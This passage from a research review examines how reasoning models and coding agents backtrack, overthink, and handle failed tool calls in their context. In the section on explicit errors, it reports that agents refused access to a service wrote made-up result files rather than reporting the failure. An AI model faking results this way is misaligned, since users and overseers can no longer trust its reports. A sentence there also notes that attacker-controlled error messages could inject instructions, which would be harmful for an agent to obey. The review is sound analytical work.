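The score ignores right answers, so it is a poor way to compare models. On the hardest problems in the MATH500 mathematics set, R1 scores worse than QwQ (65.4% against 58.2%, where lower is better), although it gets 92.5% of them right and QwQ gets 84.3%. If right answers count as zero, the order reverses, with about 4.9% for R1 and 9.1% for QwQ.

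Wang and colleagues also report that more than 70% of wrong answers contained at least one correct thought. This is probably too high. In a check on 90 known cases, the judging models accepted 18.2% of the wrong thoughts as correct. If such mistakes were independent, a response with seven thoughts, all of them wrong, would have a 75% chance of containing one that the judges accepted:

1 − (1 − 0.182)⁷ ≈ 0.75

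The judges also had the correct answer, so they may have seen how to complete a thought that the original model could not have.

### Making a model switch less

A more direct test is to discourage switching and see whether accuracy rises. Before a model picks its next token, it gives every possible token a score z, and higher scores mean higher probabilities. Wang and colleagues lowered the scores of words associated with switching, such as "alternatively", near the start of each thought:

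z′ = z − α, during the first β tokens of the thought

They set α to 3 and β to 600. Subtracting 3 from a word's score divides its odds by about 20, so a 40% chance of "alternatively" drops to about 3%. The model can still switch early if the word's score is high enough, and after 600 tokens it can switch freely.

| Model and questions | Accuracy without the penalty | Accuracy with it | Switching words per response |
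|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ, hardest MATH500 problems | 83.1% | 83.7% | 12.6 → 5.7 |
| QwQ, GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 57.6% | 59.1% | 21.1 → 7.3 |
| QwQ, AIME 2024 | 38.3% | 44.1% | 16.1 → 13.9 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, AIME 2024 | 61.4% | 64.1% | 8.2 → 4.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1, AIME 2024 | 73.8% | 74.8% | 13.8 → 5.7 |

Accuracy rose every time, but the largest gain came with the smallest fall in switching, which would be surprising if early switching caused the model's wrong answers. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so a few of them can change the result considerably. On the 60 older AIME problems that the researchers used to choose the settings, changing only β moved accuracy between 35.2% and 39.8%, with no steady trend.

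R1 gained only one point, although it used fewer than half as many switching words. Most of its switches may have been harmless, or the penalty may have suppressed about as many useful switches as harmful ones. Telling R1 in the prompt not to give up on an idea halfway lowered its accuracy slightly, to 72.4%.

### Backtracks in right and wrong answers

The main objection to counting switches is that hard questions could cause both the switching and the wrong answers. Suppose a model answers 100 easy questions with two switches each and gets 90 right, then answers 100 hard questions with ten switches each and gets 30 right. Its right answers contain an average of

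(90 × 2 + 30 × 10) / 120 = 4

switches, and its wrong answers contain

(10 × 2 + 70 × 10) / 80 = 9.

In this example, the wrong answers have more than twice as many switches even though switching doesn't affect accuracy. The 418% difference could arise the same way, because the models did switch more on harder problems.

Hassid, Synnaeve and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Overthink it. Preferring Shorter Thinking Chains for Improved LLM Reasoning*, counted backtracks in four reasoning models, with 20 responses to each question. These are their results for three mathematics competitions:

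| Model | Backtracks in right answers | Backtracks in wrong answers | Average length, right answers | Average length, wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-Nemotron-Super-49B | 106 | 269 | 88 tokens | 70 tokens |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 95 | 352 | 117 tokens | 63 tokens |
| QwQ-32B | 182 | 269 | 70 tokens | 60 tokens |
| DeepSeek-R1 (May 2025 version) | 188 | 323 | 92 tokens | 102 tokens |

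Right answers had fewer backtracks than wrong ones in every model, and longer backtracks in every model except R1. A "backtrack" here is any word or phrase from a list that, like DeepSeek's, includes "but" and "however", so the counts are probably too high. Backtrack length is the total amount of reasoning divided by the number of these words and phrases, so it is closer to the average gap between them than to the depth of any one attempt.

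The researchers also compared responses of similar length, since a longer response has more room for backtracks. Right answers still contained fewer backtracks in nearly all cases. Between 10,000 and 15,000 tokens, R1-Distill-Qwen-32B's right answers averaged 171 and its wrong ones 279. At equal length, having fewer backtracks and having longer ones are the same finding, because their average length is the total divided by the count. DeepSeek-R1 was the exception, with more backtracks in its right answers than in its wrong ones in six of the seven length ranges on mathematics. It was also the strongest of the four models, so the pattern may not hold for stronger, later models.

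Comparing responses of the same length doesn't control for difficulty, because a 12,000-token response can come from an easy question or a hard one. Hassid and colleagues control for difficulty better by comparing responses to the same question. On mathematics, R1's shortest response to each question was right 83.3% of the time, a random response 78.2% and the longest 58.9%. Differences between questions can't explain this gap, but the responses were compared by length, not by backtracking.

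This doesn't mean that shorter reasoning is always better. QwQ used about 8,400 tokens on the easiest third of the mathematics questions and 22,300 on the hardest third. On the hardest science questions, right answers were no shorter than wrong ones in any of the four models. Training on short reasoning had little effect. A 32-billion-parameter model trained on the shortest of ten responses per question reached 57.9% on mathematics, compared with 56.3% after training on random ones. A 7-billion-parameter model didn't improve at all.

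### The share of abandoned steps

Feng, Kempe and colleagues (2025), in *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?*, measured backtracking by its structure instead of by keywords. They collected 16 responses to each of about 500 mathematics and science questions from each of ten reasoning models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet turned every response into a diagram of its steps and marked the ones on branches that the response had given up. The measure is

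F = abandoned steps / all steps

so a response with 20 steps, five of them on abandoned branches, has F = 25%.

To control for difficulty, the researchers subtracted each question's average F (the share of abandoned steps) from the F of each response to it. If the 16 responses to a question average 20% and one has 35%, that response counts as 15 points above average. Responses with a lower F were more accurate in all ten models, on both mathematics and science. Accuracy was less consistently linked to length or to the proportion of text spent on rechecking, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet was actually more accurate on mathematics when it rechecked more.

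This answers the objection about hard questions, but as in Liu and colleagues' comparison, some attempts at a question may simply have gone worse than others. The measure also doesn't show whether an abandoned approach was wrong, so a response that drops a sound approach too early can have the same F as one that sensibly drops a dead end.

Feng and colleagues ran two further tests of whether abandoned branches cause errors. In one, they sampled 64 responses to each question and kept the one with the lowest F. On the 2025 AIME, this improved accuracy by roughly 5% to 13% over a random choice. They describe the result as causal evidence, but choosing among finished responses doesn't change how the model reasons. Selection would work just as well if a high F were a symptom of errors rather than their cause.

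The other, much stronger test used 80 wrong responses from DeepSeek-R1 and 160 from GPT-OSS-120B. The researchers cut each response off after an abandoned branch and let the model continue from there eight times. They repeated this with the branch deleted, and again with a short summary in its place.

| Model and branch | Correct with the branch kept | With the branch deleted | With a summary |
|---|---|---|---|
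| DeepSeek-R1, first branch | 20.9% | 29.4% | 28.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1, last branch | 9.7% | 23.8% | 22.6% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, first branch | 28.1% | 36.4% | 29.5% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, last branch | 16.5% | 27.3% | 25.2% |

The question and the earlier reasoning are the same in each row, so neither difficulty nor a bad start can explain the gains. Even after the model left the branch, the branch's text still made a right answer less likely, which fits the evidence on context contamination. In three of the four rows, a summary gave most of the benefit, so the details of the failed attempt seem to do more harm than the knowledge that it failed.

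The gains may still overstate the harm that abandoned branches do in general. All 240 responses had ended in a wrong answer, so each probably contained something that caused the error. Deleting any long passage might have removed it, and none of the edits deleted an equally long passage of sound reasoning for comparison. The test also leaves out responses that ended correctly, in which an abandoned branch may have produced something the model needed.

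### When backtracking helps and when it hurts

In *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?* (2026), Nguyen, Shojaee and colleagues changed how much small reasoning models backtracked by choosing the first word of their reasoning. The models were distilled versions of R1 with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. When the reasoning began with "Okay" or "Alright", they usually went back over their steps and wrote much longer responses. When it began with "To", they tended to answer directly. The first word changed response length by a factor of up to 5.8.

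More backtracking improved results on the standard mathematics tests, but the best amount depended on the task. The researchers used two simple kinds of question to show this:

| Task | What the model usually does | What works better |
|---|---|---|
| Naming a country's capital | Reasons at length | A direct answer, for example after "To" |
| Adding numbers in base 7 | Goes straight through the sum | Backtracking, for example after "Okay" |

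Starting with "Okay" improved performance on the base-7 sums by up to 60%. In one example, the model had to add 66 and 50. Without "Okay", it worked out the carry correctly but then wrote 116. With "Okay", it converted both numbers to base 10, added them and converted the total back, then checked the result by adding directly in base 7. Both methods gave the correct answer, 146.

The questions about capitals show the opposite problem, in which the model abandons a correct answer. When asked for the capital of Greece, the smallest model answered Athens if its reasoning began with "The". If its reasoning began with "Okay", the model mentioned Athens early on, then considered Thessaloniki and settled on it. Rechecking can't supply a fact that the model can't reliably recall, and each further pass is another chance to drop the right answer. Rechecking can help with the sum because the model can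 redo the calculation by another method and compare the results.

Differences in difficulty can't explain these effects, because the question stays the same and only the opening word changes. But that word also changes the style of the whole response, so some of the gain on the sums may come from converting to base 10 rather than from backtracking. Larger models may also be less sensitive to a single word.

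Nguyen and colleagues think the models choose badly because of their training data. DeepSeek trained them on a mixture of direct and backtracking solutions, with no explanation of why a solution used one style or the other, so a model can learn to choose by superficial cues. The researchers reproduced something similar with small models that had to follow a chain of equations. The first step offered two branches, and the training solutions took the right one without giving a reason. After training, the models were about as confident on the wrong branch as on the right one, so their confidence gave little indication that they should backtrack.

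According to the literature summary in *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026), Wu and colleagues found that accuracy rises and then falls as reasoning gets longer, and that the best length is shorter for more capable models. They attribute the fall to errors that accumulate from step to step, while *The Deterministic Horizon* attributes it to limits on how much text a model can attend to.

A test that contains only hard questions will reward long reasoning, and one that contains only easy questions will reward short answers. *OptimalThinkingBench* (2025) combines both. Its overall score is the harmonic mean of a, the accuracy on simple questions after an adjustment for unnecessary thinking, and b, the accuracy on hard ones:

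2ab / (a + b)

With thinking off, Claude Sonnet 4 gets 97.4% on the simple questions and 32.1% on the hard ones, for an overall score of 48.3. Llama-3.1-8B gets 85.1% and 3.5%, for an overall score of 6.6.

### Overthinking in coding agents

An agent can often settle a doubt by acting, for example by running the tests when it isn't sure that its fix works. In *The Danger of Overthinking*, Cuadron, Li and colleagues (2025) looked for agents that kept reasoning when they should have acted. They analysed about 3,900 runs on SWE-bench Verified in the OpenHands harness and described three behaviours.

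In "analysis paralysis", the agent keeps planning and makes little progress. In "rogue actions", it responds to a setback by issuing several actions at once, without waiting to see whether the first one worked. In "premature disengagement", it ends the task on the unchecked assumption that the fix works or that the problem is impossible.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored each run from 0 to 10, without information about whether the run had succeeded. A score of 10 means that the agent relied entirely on its own reasoning. Four people also scored 20 runs, and their scores correlated strongly with Claude's. Models with higher average scores fixed fewer bugs, and reasoning models scored higher on average (3.5) than other models (2.2).

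The link between scores and success is weak evidence that overthinking causes failure. Smaller models had higher scores, and they would be expected to fix fewer bugs in any case. Comparing runs by one model on the same bug avoids this problem. Cuadron and colleagues ran OpenAI's o1 several times at its low reasoning setting and kept the run with the lowest overthinking score:

| Setting for o1 | Bugs fixed | Total cost |
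|---|---|---|
| Low effort, one run | 21.0% | $400 |
| Low effort, lower-scoring of two runs | 27.3% | $800 |
| Low effort, lowest-scoring of three runs | 30.3% | $1,200 |
| High effort, one run | 29.1% | $1,400 |

The score clearly helps to pick out successful runs. But as with Feng and colleagues' selection test, it may help because it detects failing runs, whatever made them fail. For example, an agent that stops without checking its fix scores 10, and a judge would have reason to doubt that run even without a theory of overthinking.

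The score also doesn't measure the amount of thinking. By this definition, o1 overthought slightly more at low reasoning effort, with an average score of 2.77, than at high effort, with 2.43. The format of tool calls made a bigger difference. When o1 could call tools through its built-in mechanism instead of writing the calls as text, its score dropped from 2.43 to 1.05 and the share of bugs fixed rose from 29.1% to 47.7%. Some of the apparent overthinking may therefore come from the harness rather than the model.

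The score also doesn't detect an agent that changes course too late. The judge's instructions give the example of an agent that applies the same fix three times and gets the same error each time. This agent scores 0 because it waited for feedback after every attempt, even though it didn't use that feedback. For recovery, ignoring feedback is hardly better than not looking at it.

These models are now old, but *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?* (2026) describes similar behaviour, in cases where an agent that directs other tools did worse with thinking on. In one, the agent decided that it couldn't access an online document and gave up without searching for it. In another, it did a calculation in its reasoning and gave a confident wrong answer, although it had used the code tool correctly with thinking off. These are selected examples, so they don't show how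 often thinking has this effect.

*Don't Overthink, Don't Underthink* (Mia and Amini, 2026) tested both problems on MATH-500 and GAIA. Cases classed as over-reasoning used more computation without a matching gain in accuracy, and cases classed as under-reasoning tended to end in wrong or incomplete answers. Answer correctness is one of the paper's measures, so the second result may partly follow from how the classes were defined.

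### Long runs and late changes

If agents often change course too late, failed runs should be longer than successful ones. *Inside the Scaffold* (2026) cites a study of coding agents in which failed runs were 12% to 82% longer, and another in which failed runs contained repetitive cycles of actions. *Failure as a Process* found that most failed runs on terminal tasks continue long after success is no longer possible.

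Run length is a poor measure of lateness, though. As *Inside the Scaffold* points out, an agent can have short runs because it searches efficiently, because its harness stops it early, or because it has a small step budget. When Mehtiyev and Assunção compared runs on the same task, successful runs tended to be longer, whereas Hassid and colleagues found the opposite for reasoning text. A likely reason for the difference is that an agent's extra steps often bring in new information, such as a test result, while extra reasoning only reworks what the model already has.

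*Interpreting Coding Agents Through Their Behavioral Trajectories* (2026), which covers 143,209 runs, shows that agents with nearly equal success rates can work in consistently different ways. The model, harness and reasoning effort all affect how an agent works. An agent that revises its plan more often than another is therefore not necessarily better or worse at the task. To find out whether these revisions affect success, researchers would have to vary when an agent changes course and measure the result, as Wang and colleagues did for text. *What Resolve Rate Hides* (2026), which locates where successful and failed coding runs diverge, lists such experiments as future work.

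Agents also seem to adapt little to the task. Mehtiyev and Assunção found that each agent kept much the same strategy however complex the bug was. The more successful agents read the code first, while others began editing almost at once, and this difference was visible within the first ten steps. A harness could therefore detect early edits and prompt the agent to read more first, which would add little work even if the agent was right to start editing.

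## Keeping or removing failed attempts from the context

When a tool call fails, most harnesses leave the call and its error message in the context, but a harness can also delete both or replace them with a short note. Keeping the error message may help the agent work out what to change, but mistakes that stay in the context can also lead to more mistakes.

### The argument for keeping failures

Ji (2025), in *Context Engineering for AI Agents*, advises developers to "leave the wrong turns in the context". Ji helped build Manus, an agent that runs on other companies' frontier models. Ji argues that a model becomes less likely to try something similar when a failed action and its result stay in the context, so a harness that deletes the failure removes evidence that would help the model avoid repeating it. Ji bases this on experience building Manus and gives no measurements.

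Ji's other reason is cost. A model provider can reuse its computation from the last request up to the first point where the new request differs. In 2025, Claude Sonnet's input price was $0.30 per million reused tokens and $3 per million new ones. If a harness deletes a failed call followed by 40,000 tokens, the provider has to process those tokens again, which costs about 12 cents instead of 1.2.

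Deleting the latest call requires much less processing than deleting an older one, because little comes after it. In real coding sessions, Woo and colleagues found that the model had to process a median of 965 tokens when the harness replaced the latest failure with a note, and 1,081 when it kept the failure and added the same note. The extra processing is therefore a good reason not to edit old history, but not a reason to keep a call that has just failed.

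In the same post, Ji warns that models imitate the patterns in their context. When Manus reviewed a batch of 20 CVs, it often repeated similar actions simply because its context was full of them. Ji's remedy is to vary the wording and format of the record slightly. A model that imitates its successful actions may well imitate its failed ones too, and Ji doesn't explain why the error message should outweigh this. (According to *Context Engineering for AI Agents: Part 2* (2025), the Manus harness has changed since the post.)

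### The argument for clearing the context

Yang (2026), in *Why Retrying Fails*, recommends clearing the context before every retry and supports this with a simple model. An attempt consists of T steps, and a single wrong step makes it fail. The chance of an error at each step is ε₀ in a clean context and a higher ε₁ once a failed attempt is in the context. An attempt then succeeds with probability

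p₀ = (1 − ε₀)ᵀ in a clean context, and p₁ = (1 − ε₁)ᵀ after a failure.

The chance of at least one success in K attempts is

1 − (1 − p₀)(1 − p₁)ᴷ⁻¹

because the first attempt is clean and all the later ones are contaminated. For a task of 20 steps with ε₀ = 0.01 and ε₁ = 0.071, the numbers are:

| | Clean context every time | Failures stay in the context |
|---|---|---|
| First attempt succeeds | 82% | 82% |
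| A later attempt succeeds | 82% | 23% |
| At least one success in three attempts | 99% | 89% |

The agent would need about 14 attempts with the failures left in to match three clean ones.

The model makes some crude assumptions. The first error ends an attempt, so the agent can't recover within it, and five failed attempts contaminate the context no more than one does. The model also assumes that clearing the context brings the error rate all the way back to ε₀. Yang's conclusion that clearing is "always beneficial" follows directly from assuming that ε₁ is larger than ε₀. Developers can use the model to estimate how much harm contamination would do, but they need data to find out whether it happens.

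Yang also derives the best length for an attempt when the total number of steps is fixed. That derivation uses the chance that the first attempt succeeds instead of the chance that it fails, so the resulting formula is unreliable. The formula for K attempts is correct.

### Where the ratio of 7.1 comes from

The error rates in the example differ by a factor of 7.1, Yang's estimate for a real coding agent. The estimate comes from two figures in Verdent's *SWE-bench Verified Technical Report*, in which the company's agent fixed 76.1% of bugs on the first attempt and 81.2% within three. If the attempts had been independent and every bug equally hard, three attempts should have fixed 98.6%.

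Yang sets the success rate of the first attempt, p₀, to 76.1% and finds that the success rate of each later attempt, p₁, must be 11.3% to give 81.2% after three attempts. Assuming eight steps per attempt, the corresponding error rates per step are ε₀ = 0.034 and ε₁ = 0.239, a ratio of 7.1. Yang reports that the model fits the data with an error below 0.001, but a close fit was almost guaranteed because there was one unknown and one number to match.

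The assumption of eight steps has a limited effect on the ratio. Real attempts are often longer, and Anthropic describes an early SWE-bench run that took 12 steps and others that took more than 100. With 50 steps, the ratio would be about 7.8.

A more serious problem is that some bugs are harder than others. Suppose the agent has a 94.6% chance of fixing each of the easiest 80% of bugs on any attempt and a 2% chance of fixing each of the rest. Earlier failures have no effect on it at all. It would fix

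0.80 × 0.946 + 0.20 × 0.02 ≈ 76.1%

on the first attempt and

0.80 × (1 − 0.054³) + 0.20 × (1 − 0.98³) ≈ 81.2%

within three. These are Verdent's two figures, without any contamination. Retries do badly in this example because most of the bugs left after the first attempt are hard ones.

Yang's own comparison data show the same thing. An agent called USEagent fixed 33.2% of bugs on the first attempt and 49.5% within five. If the bugs had been equally hard and the attempts independent, it would have fixed 86.7% within five. The attempts shared no context, and Yang attributes the gap to task difficulty. But applying Yang's method to USEagent, again with eight steps, gives a contamination ratio of about 2.2, even though no contamination was possible.

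Verdent's agent may not have been able to see its failed attempts. Verdent describes "three consecutive attempts on the same issue" and compares them to the way developers try something and roll it back, but doesn't say what stayed in the context. The 7.1 figure is therefore best treated as an illustration, not as evidence that a failed attempt makes an agent seven times as error-prone.

### How the record of a failed call affects the next one

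Task difficulty drops out if researchers take a single failed call and compare the model's next step with and without the record of it. Gumaan (2026), in *Feedback That Backfires*, did this with six small models, the largest of which had 1.7 billion parameters. The models used simulated office tools such as a calendar and a contact list, and three of them also repaired short Python programs. Gumaan planted calls with typical mistakes, such as a missing argument, and measured what he calls the corrective gain:

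G = log P(failed call | context before it) − log P(failed call | context with the failure)

The record made all six models more likely to repeat the failed call, contrary to what Ji expects. The gain, which is positive when the record makes a repeat less likely, was negative in every model. Averaged over the models, the record multiplied the odds of each token of the failed call by about 2.8.

This table shows the results for the office tools. The first two columns give the probability of the failed call when the only options are that call, the correct one and two other wrong ones. The last column shows how often the model would repeat the failed call exactly if it always picked its most likely next token.

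| Model | Before the failure | After the failure | Exact repeat |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2-135M | 14% | 88% | 43% |
| SmolLM2-360M | 12% | 75% | 41% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 1% | 60% | 3% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 1% | 30% | 0% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 1% | 25% | 0% |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 5% | 48% | 27% |

On average, the probability of repeating the call rises from 0.06 to 0.54, and the rate of exact repeats rises from 0% to 19%. Nearly all the exact repeats come from the three SmolLM2 models, so they may be specific to that family. The probability rises in every model.

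To find the cause, Gumaan compared the real error message with a neutral reply, "Call recorded", that gives no hint of whether the call worked. This splits the effect into two terms:

copying = log P(failed call | call and neutral reply) − log P(failed call | context before it)

meaning = log P(failed call | call and error message) − log P(failed call | call and neutral reply)

The two terms add up to −G. For Qwen2.5-0.5B they are 9.91 and 4.00, so G is −13.91. Across the six models, 83% of the effect comes from copying, where the model is likely to write the call again simply because it is in the context.

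The meaning term would be clearly negative if the models had used the error message to avoid the call. With the office tools it was slightly positive, possibly because the message mentions the tool and the argument again. It was slightly negative on the Python programs, so the models did use the error messages a little there, but copying had a far stronger effect.

A longer explanation in the error message that named the right argument had no measurable effect on whether the agent repeated a failed call, and neither did an instruction not to repeat failed calls. Quoting the failed call in the error message made a repeat somewhat more likely, as did a second failure of the same call.

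Replacing the call with a short description of what had gone wrong removed 76% of the effect. A bare note that attempt 1 had failed worked at least as well in the models Gumaan tested with both. The improvement therefore came from removing the call, although an agent may still need the description to work out what to do instead.

The planted mistakes probably make the effect look larger than it would be for a model's own mistakes. The model was very unlikely to make most of the planted calls, so their probability had a lot of room to rise. A call that the model chose itself starts with a much higher probability.

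### What happens when the agent makes its own mistakes

Gumaan also let one model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, work on 24 office tasks for up to six steps each. It made its own mistakes and always picked its most likely next token. The harness dealt with failed calls in six ways:

| Treatment of failed calls | Tasks solved | Failed calls that repeat an earlier one | Runs that end in a loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the call and error | 42% | 31% | 29% |
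| Keep them, with an instruction not to repeat | 58% | 24% | 17% |
| Replace them with a description | 33% | 16% | 8% |
| Keep them, but block the exact call | 42% | 8% | 12% |
| Replace them and block the exact call | 33% | 7% | 4% |
| Delete them | 33% | 80% | 67% |

Deleting failed calls led to by far the most repetition, but we can learn very little about the model from this result. Deleting a failed call restores the context that produced it, so a model that always picks its most likely token will write the same call again. If a run has one successful step followed by the same failure five times, four of the five failures are repeats, a repetition rate of 80%.

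Blocking a call also has limits. In one run, the model wrote a file-saving call that the tool couldn't parse. When the harness blocked that exact call, the model kept the faulty part and added pieces of the error message as an extra argument. The new call was different but brought the model no closer to saving the file.

None of the changes to the record helped the model solve more tasks. Instructing it not to repeat failed calls raised the number solved from 10 to 14, even though the instruction had no clear effect on repetition. The experiment used only one very small model and 24 tasks, so the reason for the improvement is unclear. Gumaan points out that 18% of the model's actions were ordinary sentences instead of the tool calls the harness needed, a problem that no way of handling failed calls can fix.

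### Larger models and the position of the error

The 13 models in Woo and colleagues' experiments had between 3 and 70 billion parameters. The researchers gave each model a conversation in which a tool call had just failed and looked at what it did next. They compared five versions of the conversation:

| Version | Failed call and error | What the harness adds |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | Kept | Nothing |
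| Advice only | Kept | A sentence of advice at the end of the error message |
| Replacement | Removed | A note with advice, at the end of the user's request |
| Replacement in a new turn | Removed | The same note, in a new user turn |
| Addition | Kept | The same note, in a new user turn after the failure |

The advice was to repeat the call, correct it, or stop and tell the user, depending on the error. The note repeated the failed call's name, its arguments and the error message, so the wording of the call stayed in the context even when the harness removed the original. The experiment therefore can't test Gumaan's finding that removing the wording helps.

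It tests whether the original exchange is worth keeping once the model has the note. For most models, keeping it made almost no difference. Excluding the two Llama models that account for most of the gap, the replacement and addition versions differed by at most 0.2 percentage points on invented conversations.

Those two Llama models had trouble stopping after errors they couldn't fix themselves, such as a refused permission. Llama-3.3-70B stopped in 95% of such cases when the conversation was unchanged, but in only 2% when a note replaced the failure. It stopped every time when the failure was kept and the note was added after it.

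The smaller Llama-3.1-8B hardly ever stopped even in the unchanged conversation, so removing the failure can't be the whole explanation. When a note replaced the failure, adding "Do not call any tool again" had no effect in 60 cases. But the model stopped in 58 of 60 cases when its context contained three of its own failed calls. This is roughly the effect Ji hopes a record of failures will have, whereas in Gumaan's tests a second failure made another repeat more likely.

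Woo and colleagues also tested 30 points from real coding sessions. Qwen3.6-27B took the right action in 57.8% of cases when the harness kept the failure and added the note, and in 45.6% when the note replaced the failure. The gap shrinks to 6.7 percentage points, which could be chance, if a response that also contains other calls doesn't count as right. The other model tested on these sessions, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, showed no clear difference. Both models did 34 percentage points better when the harness kept the failure and added the note than when it left the conversation unchanged, so the note and its advice mattered much more than whether the failure stayed.

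### Gains on explicit errors

A harness can add such a note only when it detects a failure, so the method is limited to explicit errors. On ToolMaze, it helped mostly with temporary errors. Among models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, the pass rate rose from 2.7% to 28.3% under temporary errors, but only from 48.3% to 51.0% under permanent ones. Larger models gained about 10 points with each type of error.

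The harness gave the right advice for 29.8% of these errors and no advice for 66.3%, because it had to infer the type of error from the text. Woo and colleagues also tested a version that was given the exact type of every planted fault. It did 17 to 19 points better, even though it put the advice inside the tool's reply, where advice had generally worked less well. For most harnesses, then, identifying the type of error is probably more valuable than finding the best place to put the advice.

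The note also made a coding agent more likely to report that it was stuck. In six small projects, the agent had to fetch data from a service that always refused access. Without the note, Qwen3-8B reported the problem in 67% of runs and wrote a made-up result file in 33%, while Qwen3-32B did each in 50%. With the note, both models reported the problem after one request in every run and never made up a result. There were only 12 runs with the note, but the difference is large.

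The note copies text from a tool into a user turn, which models are generally trained to give more weight than tool output. An attacker who controls an error message could use this to slip in instructions. Woo and colleagues point out this risk but didn't test it.

### Why the gain changes sign

Woo and colleagues calculated Gumaan's corrective gain for their own models and found a positive value of about 0.45 per token for the models of 3 to 35 billion parameters and 0.52 for the larger ones. On average, recording a failure made these models less likely to repeat the call, but in about 12% of cases it made them more likely to repeat it.

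Model size is the obvious explanation, since the larger model copied less within each family that Gumaan tested. A line through his six models reaches zero at 37.6 billion parameters, but he warns against relying on it because leaving out one model can move that point anywhere from 20 to 79 billion. The positive average for Woo and colleagues' smaller group suggests that the change happens at a smaller size.

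But the two studies also used different kinds of failed calls. Many of the calls in Woo and colleagues' conversations were sensible but failed because a service was down or access was denied. A model would probably have made these calls itself, so their probability was already high and had little room to rise. Gumaan's calls contained unusual mistakes and started with a low probability. Some of the difference in sign could therefore come from the calls, and finding out how much would require testing the same calls on small and large models.

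A positive gain isn't always good, either. A harness should discourage an agent from repeating a badly formed call but encourage it to retry after a dropped connection, so the error again has to be diagnosed first.

### When deleting a failure leads to the same failure

Ji's advice is about single failed actions within a run and Yang's is about whole attempts, so the two conflict less than they seem to. The effect of deleting failures from the context also depends on how the model picks its next token.

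Suppose a model has two possible calls at some step, and gives the wrong one a probability of 70% and the right one 30%. It makes the wrong call. These are its chances of making the right call next:

| Treatment of the failed call | How the model picks | Chance of the right call |
|---|---|---|
| Delete it | Always the most likely call | 0% |
| Delete it | At random, by probability | 30% |
| Keep it, and the record lowers the wrong call to 40% | At random, by probability | 60% |
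| Keep it, and the record raises the wrong call to 90% | At random, by probability | 10% |

Deleting the failed call guarantees a repeat only in the first row. Gumaan's 80% comes from that situation, so it isn't evidence against clearing the context of a model that samples its output. For such a model, deleting the call works better than keeping it if the corrective gain is negative, and worse if the gain is positive.

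Many agents fall in between, because developers often lower the "temperature", which makes likely tokens even more likely. At a temperature of 0.2, the 70% in this example becomes nearly 99%, so the agent would almost always make the same call again if the failure were deleted.

Yang's figure of 99% for three clean attempts also relies on the unstated assumption that the attempts differ. If the context, the environment and the model's choices are identical each time, the second and third attempts repeat the first, and the success rate stays at 82%. In practice the attempts usually differ a little. Woo and colleagues cite measurements in which success rates on SWE-bench Verified varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points between runs.

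There is better evidence for starting again after a long failed attempt. In Feng and colleagues' experiment, deleting an abandoned line of reasoning made a right answer more likely, and replacing it with a short summary worked nearly as well in most cases. A summary also changes the context without repeating the failed attempt word for word, which is close to what Gumaan recommends. An agent that has already changed files needs the summary more than a model solving a maths problem does. If a failed attempt created a database table, a fresh attempt with no record of it may fail because the table already exists.

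### What is known about frontier models

Gumaan's models are tiny by current standards, and the models in Woo and colleagues' experiments are all open and have at most 70 billion parameters. The best evidence on stronger models comes from Cheng and colleagues, who found that wrong solutions in the context lowered the scores of GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro on competition mathematics by only a few points on average. That average is uncertain. With one wrong solution in the context, GPT-5's score fell by nearly six points on one set of 13 problems and rose by about one point on another set of 16.

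Cheng and colleagues also tested whether a warning removes the harm for open models. They labelled the solution in the context as wrong and told the model not to copy its answer. Accuracy still fell on most of the benchmarks, and in the Game of 24 the new answers still resembled the wrong one. This counts against Ji's argument, since a clear signal of failure wasn't enough to make these models avoid a bad approach.

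When models worked out for themselves that the solution was wrong, two from the Nemotron family did about as well as they did without the wrong solution, and sometimes better, but GPT-OSS-20B still did much worse. This comparison makes the models look better than they are, because it includes only responses in which they recognized the error, and those responses were probably to easier problems. Rewriting or filtering the wrong solution in a separate step helped, as did training models to start afresh after rejecting it, but neither fully restored accuracy.

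A failed attempt at a maths problem is also of little use to the model. An agent's failed call may show that a file has moved or that a service needs a token, and the benefit of keeping that information could easily outweigh the few points GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro lost. Stronger models seem to get stuck less often. Anthropic reported that its updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet, now an old model, tried several solutions where older models kept making the same mistake. Kwa and colleagues found fewer repeated actions in o1's failures than in GPT-4's. These observations make Ji's advice more plausible for strong models, but they don't isolate the effect of leaving failures in the context.

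Developers can test this on their own agents without access to token probabilities. They can restart an agent many times from just after a failed call, keeping the failure in half of the runs and replacing it with a short description in the other half. Counting both repeated calls and finished tasks matters, because Gumaan's small model repeated itself less without solving more tasks.

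## When an error can no longer be recovered from

Restarting an agent many times from the same point after an error can show whether it can still complete its task. If it succeeds in 20 of 40 restarts, recovery is still possible. If all 40 fail, the operator gains little by letting it continue.

The more common method is to read the record of a failed run and judge where it went wrong. This takes far fewer resources than restarts, but the reader sees only the path the agent took and often knows how it ended. Restarts show how else the run could have gone, though only for that agent and within its remaining steps. When researchers applied both methods to the same runs, the methods usually identified different steps.

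### The decisive error

Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *CORRECT*, define the decisive error as the earliest step whose correction would have turned a failed run into a success. If R is 1 for success and 0 for failure, it is

k* = min { k : R(run) = 0 and R(run with step k corrected) = 1 }

The transcript of a failed run doesn't show how the run would have gone if the error had been corrected, so the reader has to imagine it. In *TRAJDEBUG*, Qi, Yin and colleagues (2026) assume that everything after the correction goes well, but a real agent might make another serious mistake five steps later.

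People often disagree about which error was decisive. Yu and colleagues report that annotators spent over 30 hours on fewer than 200 failed multi-agent runs and disagreed in more than half of the cases.

One reason is that a failed run usually contains many errors to choose from. Qi and colleagues found 381 in a sample of 50 failed runs, and held one error in each run responsible for the failure. The agents later repaired most of the other 331 errors (61.9%), while 31.4% persisted to the end. The remaining 6.6% were never repaired but did no harm. For example, one agent counted four search results as two but never used the count.

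### From the decisive error to lock-in

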